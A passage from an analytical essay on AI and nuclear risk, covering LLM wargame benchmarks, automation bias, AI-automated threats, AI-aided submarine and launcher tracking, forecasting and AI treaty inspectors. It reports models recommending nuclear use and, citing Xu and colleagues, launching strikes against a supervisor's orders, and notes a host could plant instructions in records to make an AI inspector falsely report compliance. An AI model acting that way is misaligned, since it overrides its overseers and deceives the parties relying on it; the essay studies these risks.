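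Payne sees such games chiefly as a research tool and doesn't propose that models make nuclear decisions. Models can play thousands of crises, far more than people have time for, and planners could use the results in peacetime without involving a machine in launch decisions. This is useful if the models behave enough like human leaders. Researchers could check that against human wargames, but not against history, since no leader has ever used nuclear weapons on a rival that could retaliate with its own.

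*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used no scoring. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action to real countries in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half the scenarios were crises, and the rest concerned arms control, another country's nuclear programme, or whether to build nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 answers.

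In the crises, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. The share recommending the use of nuclear weapons was below 2% for every model and zero for Claude.

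The models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, about the rate expected even from an adviser that gives its preferred answer 85% of the time. More seriously, on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked once could receive a nuclear recommendation that the next run would not repeat. Asking several times would easily expose this inconsistency, but it would not make the advice good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

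Advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when North Korea was asking and about 10% when the United States was. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, but Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show whether it is. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

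The arms control scenarios test whether AI advisers would support arms control, the alternative to relying on AI. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperating in 72% and 69% of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT favoured cooperation in 59% and 56%. But the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Since most real negotiations are about conditions, the high refusal rates probably reflect the limited options more than the advice a government would receive. Restraint in crises also did not guarantee support for arms control, since Claude was among the least forceful models in crises but refused arms control more often than five of the other seven.

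The language a model reasons in can change its recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country on the last move of a ten-round board game. The country had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, so a launch won the game with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent chose the board-game setting because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

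When the country was already winning and had nothing to gain from a nuclear launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to write its analysis in. The model recommended a launch in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93% when told to reason in English, although that instruction was the only change from the original English runs. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in at least two-thirds of their runs in every language.

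In Japanese, Claude's reasoning more often mentioned the moral consequences or the number of deaths. Among the English runs, Claude also launched less often when it used such language (1 of 13 runs) than when it did not (11 of 17). Touchent cannot say whether the moral language caused the restraint. Either way, a government faces the problem that two staffs could ask the same model the same question in different languages and brief their leaders differently.

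GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes it possible to see how far the set-up determined the result.

| Experiment | The model's task | What the rules rewarded | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | Nothing | Under 2% of crisis answers |
| Payne | A game of up to 40 turns | Acting more forcefully than the rival | 64% of games, possibly including threats |
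| Touchent | The last move of a board game | Winning, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The percentages differ partly because they use different units. A game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the questions and rewards in each experiment. A government cannot use any of these percentages to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real leader. Together, they show that whoever words the question can largely determine the answer, which is a good reason not to treat a model as an independent source of advice.

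The models in these experiments are already behind the newest ones, as Payne expected they soon would be. More capable models might be steadier, but greater capability does not guarantee restraint. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour and models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

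### How people treat a machine's advice

A model made the choice in all these simulations, but most nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The simulations therefore test the advice a leader might hear. The leader's response would depend partly on automation bias, which can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgement.

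*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Petrov, by contrast, was right to distrust his system in 1983. Neither always trusting software nor always doubting it would have worked in both cases.

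*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries trusted an algorithm's advice too little or too much. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

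In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, which suggests that military training can reduce the problem. But the cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They also took the test about two years or more after the public did, and AI had become much more familiar in that time, which may account for some of the difference. The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake.

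Making the software more accurate does not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right, just as officers would find it hard to doubt a very reliable warning sensor. A language model makes the problem worse because it can generate fluent arguments for its mistakes.

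Armies already use decision-support systems in combat, though the publicly known cases involve conventional targets. Ukraine has systems that combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to suggest targets in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

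The clearest figures are for the American Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning, including image recognition, to identify targets. Before 2026, a 20-person army unit using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

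These reports are good evidence that AI can speed up staff work, but they contain no evidence on whether it improves nuclear decisions. They also show that one military used the time it saved to attack thousands of targets in a short period. Its commanders could have spent that time deliberating instead. Commanders in a nuclear crisis would have stronger reasons to deliberate, though they might be less willing to wait if a rival was also speeding up.

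### Automated threats and human wargames

A government might also automate its forces to frighten a rival. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that made it. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one can win by throwing away the steering wheel. A computer set to launch automatically could similarly make the threat believable by removing the government's ability to back down.

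Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against NATO air or missile attacks on his forces, then an explicit threat to answer such attacks with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the attack.

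| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Did it raise fear of an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
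| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No | Yes; support for defying it fell by 9 points | Not clearly |

The results for Members of Parliament matter most, because they are closer to real decisions, but these results are mixed. Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, although they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated system would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. In the first experiment with the public, making the nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated.

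Real threats would probably be less persuasive than those in the survey. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of that, and showing how the system worked might help the rival defeat it. Even so, the experiments reveal an incentive that better technology would not remove. A leader may value automation because it looks dangerous, and safer software would serve that purpose less well.

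Another fear is that a government will fire first if it believes hackers could disable its nuclear forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined this in a wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Uncertainty and fear about such vulnerabilities gave the players no immediate incentive to strike first. This is modest good news about one way AI-assisted hacking might cause a war, though players in a wargame know nobody will die.

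Experiments on the same subject can give different results depending on their form. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares survey experiments with a wargame called SIGNAL, both designed to test whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. The surveys found that they did, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. Survey respondents give a first reaction to a fixed text, while wargame players can negotiate, see the consequences of a move and change course. The British results on automated threats might also shrink in a wargame, and so might the nuclear share in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, whose fixed options resemble a survey's.

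### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether people handle a nuclear crisis better with AI advice than with only more time or better staff work. That comparison matters most for deciding whether AI is needed, since a government can also give up launch on warning, rehearse crises more often or hire more analysts. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, has called on governments to fund experimental wargames on how AI influences people making hard decisions, while the results can still shape policy.

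A suitable trial would put experienced officials through the same simulated crises and randomly assign them to five groups. The first would work under ordinary conditions, the second would get more time, the third would get additional human analysts, and the fourth would get a language model. The fifth would get both the model and more time, to test whether the two work better together than either does alone.

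The trial would need a way to score decisions, but real crises have no agreed correct answers. Designers could partly solve this by writing fictional crises with hidden facts, such as whether a radar warning is genuine or troop movements are only an exercise. They could then measure how accurately each group judged those facts and how often it took an irreversible step based on false information. They could not use scores to determine how much risk a leader should accept to protect an ally, because well-informed people disagree about that.

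The experiments would also have to include crises in which the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials judge 70% of crises correctly without help, and that AI advice is right in nine crises out of ten. Officials who receive it judge 85% of crises correctly when it is right, but only 30% when it is wrong. Their overall success would rise to 79.5%. But if an extra hour without AI raised it to 82%, the time would help more than the advice. The average can also hide the most serious errors, because a single confident mistake about an incoming attack could outweigh many small gains.

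If officials in the ordinary group made a disastrous mistake in 20% of crises, such a trial would need about 200 independent crises per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 per group. Schneider and colleagues' 580 players would be enough to detect the larger effect only if most of them played alone, but real crisis decisions involve teams.

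The result would probably depend on how much time the officials had. If AI advice helped only when they had ten minutes, a launch rule that gave them more time might make the advice unnecessary. If it still helped when they had a day and a full staff, the case for using it would be much stronger, because longer deadlines and more analysts could not fully replace it. Even then, the trial would be evidence only for using the model it tested, not a more advanced one.

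## Whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to destroy

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no leader ever took its advice. If AI helped one government find another's hidden missiles, that government might begin to think it could destroy them at the start of a crisis. The satellites that count launchers to verify a treaty can also locate those launchers for an attack.

### Why surviving weapons discourage attack

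A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A rival that expects retaliation has little reason to strike first. The country can also take time to question a warning or keep talking, because it won't lose its weapons by waiting. If the weapons are vulnerable, both governments have a reason to hurry. The stronger one might attack to remove the threat, and the weaker one might fire before it loses the chance.

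A missile silo's location is known, but its concrete and steel can withstand anything short of a very close explosion. A mobile launcher, usually a large truck, has little armour and survives by leaving its base and moving about. A missile submarine hides in water that light and radar barely penetrate. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), American missile submarines range over tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier for American attack submarines to detect, so both countries keep most of theirs in "bastions", seas close to home that their ships, aircraft and shore defences can protect.

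### From better sensors to a disarming strike

Strategists call attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons "counterforce". In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect. According to a summary of a talk by Lieber at King's College London, this is because accurate missiles have weakened the protection of silos and remote sensing has weakened concealment. Accurate missiles threaten silos with or without AI, so AI matters mainly for weapons that rely on concealment.

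1. Satellites, aircraft, radio intercepts and underwater microphones collect more data than analysts can examine. Machine learning filters the data and combines the different kinds.
2. Faint traces that mean little separately then reveal a launcher or submarine, and software follows it from one observation to the next.
3. A government that can follow nearly all of a rival's hidden weapons may believe it could destroy them before they fire.
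4. The rival learns of this or suspects it, and scatters its weapons, builds more or prepares to launch sooner.

The third step requires near-perfect performance. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability *q*. The attacker destroys all ten with probability *q*^10, so at least one survives with probability 1 − *q*^10. An attacker who finds each launcher 95% of the time, and destroys 95% of those it finds, has a *q* of about 0.9, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one survives. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a *q* of about 0.999.

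One tracking network would probably monitor all the launchers, so their survival isn't really independent. The last three rows of the table use invented figures and don't assume independence.

| How the attack works | Average chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| Independent, *q* = 0.9 | 90% | 65% | 1 |
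| Independent, *q* = 0.99 | 99% | 10% | 0.1 |
| The attacker destroys either all ten (90% of the time) or none | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| *q* = 0.99, with a 10% chance that tracking fails entirely | 89% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Even odds of a tracking breakthrough: *q* = 0.99 with it, 0.5 without | 74.5% | 55% | 2.55 |

If each launcher has an average 90% chance of being destroyed, an all-or-nothing system destroys the whole force far more often than independent attacks do, but all ten launchers survive when it fails. An attacker who trusts a *q* of 0.99 and overlooks a possible shared failure, such as jamming or a software fault, underestimates the chance of retaliation by almost half. The defender can instead overestimate the chance that some of its force survives. If it assumed that each launcher independently had a 74.5% chance of being destroyed, it would put the chance of at least one surviving at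 95%, even though a possible breakthrough had cut it to 55%.

The defender's command links are another shared weakness. If an attacker cuts the only way to send orders, the surviving launchers may be useless. The defender could give commanders advance authority to fire, but that makes an unauthorised launch easier.

People also disagree about how much certainty deterrence needs. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter in a collection from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because no leader would accept a 10% chance of losing a city. This is persuasive when the alternative to attacking is peace, but a leader who is convinced that the rival will strike within hours weighs that 10% against the much worse prospect of being struck first.

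### Submarines and the physics of sound

Submarine tracking is much older than machine learning. Cote (2019) writes that during the Cold War the oceans essentially hid American missile submarines but not Soviet ones. In the 1950s the US Navy secretly developed long arrays of underwater microphones that could track even its own *George Washington*, the first American missile submarine. American attack submarines also trailed Soviet submarines from port. In 1986 the Navy's published strategy included hunting Soviet missile submarines inside their bastions throughout a war.

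Submarines have become much quieter since then. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. A retired US Navy intelligence officer testified in 2018 that American forces could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage over Russia and China that it once had over the Soviet Navy.

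Sound travels far in water, but differences in temperature and pressure bend it, and the sea is noisy. *Active sonar* sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the pulse alerts a submarine to the search. *Passive sonar* detects sound without sending out a pulse, so it can stay secret, but it usually gives the direction of a sound without a reliable distance. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

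AI helps most clearly in passive sonar, where it picks faint signals out of the noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

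False alarms explain part of this pessimism about detection. A sonar system searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. If it is too sensitive, false contacts overwhelm it, and tracking software links some of them into convincing tracks of nonexistent submarines. Theory shows that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI therefore can't solve the problem by analyzing the same poor data more thoroughly, though it might help design better sensors.

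Stefanick also calculated how long a search would take under assumptions that favour the hunter. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. The Americans know which fifth of the bastion each target is in, so two hunters search each fifth, an area of 600,000 square kilometres. They travel at 10 km per hour, detect everything within 10 km on either side and have no false alarms. Each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour and needs 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to search its area.

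That would be enough if the submarines stayed still, but a moving submarine can enter water the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine within *t* days is therefore roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which reaches 95% after about 180 days. A disarming strike requires finding all five at nearly the same time, and the chance of finding them all within one day is about one in a billion.

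If AI doubled the detection range, it would halve the 180 days. A tenfold increase would cut them to about 18, but the chance of finding all five submarines within a day would still be only about 1 in 14,000. An attacker can avoid the search by following submarines from port, as happened in the Cold War, but the defender can concentrate its own sensors and patrols near port.

Underwater drones might not be a cheaper way to keep up the pursuit, because it would take so many of them. Few can match a submarine's endurance, so each would have to hand over to another, and the handover could happen anywhere. If drones could signal to one another across 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them. Many more would be in transit or under repair, and signals that carry 10 km would probably reveal the drones' positions.

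Some forecasts are much bolder. An article published by City St George's, a London university, in September 2025 suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. ChinaTalk also discusses ocean transparency as something future AI might achieve. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, claim a planned sensor network could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%, though British analysts qualify this claim. Even if the 5% figure were right, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, assuming their chances were independent.

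*China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes the design of a network in China's "Transparent Ocean" programme that links seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites through AI software. China is still researching and building prototypes. Chinese researchers have tested a sensitive magnetic detector on a drone, but tracking submarines with such detectors would require a huge network of them. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult.

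He does expect the programme to threaten American submarines near China over time, since China can lay sensors close to its own coast. The threat is mainly to the attack submarines that would fight in a war over Taiwan, because American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean.

Lieber and Press's case is weakest for submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Snyder and Pelopidas object that the two gave no technically valid basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. The later analyses support that objection. Russian and Chinese submarines are less secure, though the search calculation suggests that an attacker would struggle to destroy them all at once.

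### Mobile launchers

There is less public evidence on mobile launchers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. The scholars expected it to threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity", so they were describing a future threat rather than a working system. Satellites can photograph launchers at known bases, but following dozens of them through forests, tunnels and bad weather until a warhead arrives is much harder.

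Even a correct sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher driving at 30 km per hour can be anywhere within 15 km of where it was seen by the end of a half-hour missile flight, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If one warhead can wreck a launcher within 5 km, the attacker needs at least nine warheads to be sure of destroying it. If the missile takes only ten minutes, or if later sightings can correct its aim, one warhead may be enough. Having to stay on roads reduces the area a launcher can reach, so a small country with few roads has much less room to hide its launchers than Russia or China.

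The defender can also deceive the software. Researchers have hidden cars from an aerial image classifier by placing printed patterns on their roofs or on the ground around them. Inflatable decoys and false radio signals could add false targets. An attacker can retrain a classifier once it knows the trick, but a government would probably save its best tricks for a war, when the attacker has no time to retrain. Allison and Herzog report that software that analyses heat images has shown early promise in nuclear monitoring, but deliberate concealment still makes automated detection difficult.

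### Whether AI helps the hunter or the hider more

AI can help the defender too. Software could plan routes that avoid satellite passes, vary them so that a rival can't learn a pattern, and control decoys. It could also detect intruders on command networks and reroute messages when a link fails. These are specialised tools that a country can test on its own forces, whereas an attacker can't practise against a rival's wartime behaviour.

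Stefanick argues that undersea technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years, because countries can install and maintain it more easily near home. Seabed sensors can detect a hunting submarine the whole time it searches a bastion, the defended waters where missile submarines patrol. If the sensors detect hunters at rate *a* and hunters detect missile submarines at rate *b*, the defender makes the first detection with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, the defender detects first 75% of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer over the sensors, and remotely controlled mines make the pursuit more dangerous.

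This advantage depends on money and geography. Russia and China have large navies and protected seas, but a country with a few launchers and weak air defences has neither. AI-aided tracking is therefore most likely to endanger small arsenals, whose owners may react most drastically. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the concern that smaller nuclear states may "go early and go massively" to avoid losing their weapons.

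### Why a mistaken fear is dangerous

A government acts on what it believes about its weapons, whether or not the belief is true. If it overestimates a rival's ability to track them and adopts launch on warning, the next false alarm will be just as dangerous as if the rival could track them. Governments that already have a launch-on-warning policy are also much less likely to give it up if they doubt that their missiles would survive an attack.

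If a country overestimates its rival's sonar, the rival can't easily correct the mistake. Proving that its sonar is poor would mean revealing how it works, which would help the other side evade it, and the other side might suspect a trick anyway. Such suspicions can be justified, as the secrecy around American tracking during the Cold War shows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn of a related danger, that a country might attack a rival's AI programme because it believed advanced AI would bring dominance.

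Fears that nuclear forces might not survive an attack already influence policy debates. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that proposes mobile land-based missiles in case AI and new sensors expose American submarines. China and Russia worry about their own mobile missiles. The United States says China may be moving towards launch on warning and cites China's new silos as evidence. A retired Chinese officer has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. These examples don't show that AI caused the changes, because missile defence and accurate conventional weapons produce the same fears.

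Their account of the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan shows how little time a government may have to judge an attack. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, reportedly with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to decide whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Whatever India intended, an attack so close to the command centres could have looked like the start of a disarming strike.

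### Remedies without AI

A country can protect its weapons without waiting for a treaty by building decoys, adding command links or buying more launchers. At *q* = 0.9, going from ten launchers to twenty raises the chance that at least one survives from 65% to 88%. But a rival may see the new launchers as preparation for an attack and build more of its own. Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, which would add to the pressure to build.

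Limits on warheads make a disarming strike harder even if tracking improves. At nine warheads per launcher, an attack on 150 dispersed launchers would use 1,350, most of the 1,550 that New START allowed. The attacker would have few left for silos, submarine bases or a second round. Better tracking weakens this protection by reducing the number of warheads needed for each launcher, so both sides might have to lower the limit as tracking improved.

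Missile defence makes surviving weapons less useful for deterrence. In the earlier example of ten launchers, with one warhead each and *q* = 0.9, defences that stop 80% of the warheads surviving the first strike would cut the chance that at least one gets through from 65% to 18%. A new limit on defences, like the one in the ABM Treaty, could partly offset better tracking without restricting AI, but the United States has shown little interest in one since it left that treaty.

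Governments could also limit the tracking itself, by promising not to trail missile submarines or by keeping attack submarines out of agreed bastions, the protected waters where a country keeps its missile submarines. The owner of a bastion could check compliance there with its own seabed sensors. Stefanick quotes a study of China's submarines by David Logan, which suggests that the United States may have to weigh limits on hunting them against its conventional advantages. The United States would have to give up part of its advantage at sea, and China's probable patrol areas include waters where the two navies would fight in a conventional war. Limits on analysis software would be much harder to verify, because a program that finds launchers can run on any large computer and use images collected for other purposes.

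## What more advanced AI could add, and the risks of racing to build it

Early warning and checking treaty compliance mostly require specialised tools, so the case for building more advanced AI depends on tasks that only a more capable general system could do. The main candidates are forecasting crises, finding treaty terms that several rivals would accept, inspecting secrets without revealing them, and giving a coalition the power to enforce disarmament.

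### Forecasting crises

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes a race to build advanced AI but acknowledges that such AI could help keep the peace. The paper suggests that AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mistaken beliefs that lead governments to misjudge each other. If AI also predicted events better than analysts do, a government would have more warning that a border dispute was turning into a war. It could then send diplomats or cancel a military exercise while that was still easy.

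Skilled forecasters can give earlier warning. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead.

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of AI systems against a team of professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a gap small enough to be easily explained by chance, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the site's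 seasonal cup for the first time. These systems use large language models, so their success is evidence for general-purpose AI rather than specialised software.

De Neufville (2026) admits in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he did not think AI was close to human performance, but now he thinks it is. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the tournament results support his view.

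Some other claims of human-level forecasting are weaker because they rely on backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. Information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a test on 177 past questions. The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, but only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to the model's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

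Even a live tournament can't show much about the accuracy of nuclear war forecasts. If each of 100 independent crises had a 1% chance of turning nuclear, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did. In that case, a forecaster who had put the chance at 0.1% would score better than one who had correctly said 1%. Tournament questions also mostly concern public events, whereas a nuclear crisis may depend on what a few leaders privately intend.

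A forecast can also make war more likely, because a government has a stronger reason to attack first if a system it trusts predicts that its rival will probably attack within days. If ten professionals do about as well as the best AI systems, a government that wants better warning can hire professionals. AI has the advantage that it can follow hundreds of disputes at once, but existing models can already do that.

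### Finding terms that three rivals accept

A treaty among the United States, Russia and China might have to settle warhead numbers, missile defence, inspections, submarine patrols, launch notifications and new types of missile. If each of these six issues had five options, there would be 15,625 possible packages. Governments conceal which packages they would accept, because a negotiator who reveals the least they would accept usually gets no more than that. Each government could give its priorities in confidence to an AI mediator, which could search for a package that all three preferred to no treaty and then erase the information.

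There is little evidence that AI mediators would help governments negotiate over weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues as evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. But people discussing public policy have less reason to lie than governments bargaining over weapons. A government could exaggerate its demands to an AI mediator just as it would to a human one, and a more capable mediator would not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

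A mediator also can't find an acceptable treaty if none exists, and American and Russian demands for parity may be impossible to reconcile with China's arsenal. AI might help by proposing trades across issues, such as limits on missile defence in return for fewer warheads, but negotiators have known about that trade since 1972. The main obstacle since New START ended has been that the three governments are not negotiating.

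Rendall and colleagues also mention the possibility that advanced AI could let countries make binding commitments. For example, two governments could each deposit money with an AI system instructed to pay the violator's deposit to the other side after a proven violation. Neither government could then back out when cheating became attractive.

Before accepting such an arrangement, each government would need to know how the system would behave in new situations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against relying on current tests for this, because they can't establish what a model is inclined to do. The governments would also need proof that the system in use was the one they had tested. A government could also use the same technology to make a threat of nuclear retaliation irrevocable, which would remove its chance to reconsider after a false alarm.

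### A go-between that keeps secrets

The most promising proposal for nuclear verification is an AI inspector that examines secret material and reports only whether a country is complying. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general version of this idea, in which a capable model replaces a trusted third party.

1. The parties agree on a model, the question it will answer and the form of the answer, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".
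2. Each party enters its private information into a sealed computing environment.
3. The model examines the information, and the environment blocks every output except the agreed answer.
4. The environment keeps no memory of the information.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI inspectors to check whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. Unlike a human inspector, who might learn or leak other secrets, an AI inspector could report only its verdict. The paper calls the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and proposes it for AI projects, not for nuclear weapons.

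With this method, a capable language model might be able to judge whether forty years of production records, maintenance logs and shipping orders fit a country's declared stock of warheads. Existing techniques can't do this. An information barrier, for example, works for questions that engineers can reduce to a measurement, such as whether an object contains enough enriched uranium. The host would reveal less under the new method, so it could allow checks that it now refuses, and a treaty on stored warheads might become possible.

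Getting rivals to trust the system is much harder than getting it to read the records. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model inside a protected area of a chip that keeps the computation private and produces evidence of which program ran. In a comparison with cryptography, ordinary AI models and earlier private systems, only this design met all six requirements, which its designers set themselves. But both governments would have to trust the chip, the same problem that led the American team working on warhead confirmation to do without computers.

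Fujimoto and Benz identify another difference between the two kinds of inspection. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so they used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could check the measurement against objective standards, but no comparable method exists for checking how an AI system will behave.

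The host also supplies the records, and could forge them or hide instructions in them that cause the model to report compliance. Physical inspections could catch some forgeries, but the AI inspector would then supplement human inspectors, not replace them.

Even a perfect inspector would reveal secret information if it answered too many questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could identify one hiding place among about a million. A treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often they could be asked.

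### Enforcing disarmament

The most ambitious hope is that advanced AI would let one country or coalition compel others to accept a safer world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought a comfortable lead would give the country time to make the technology safe and let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The regime he proposed was for AI, but the same power might be used to enforce nuclear disarmament.

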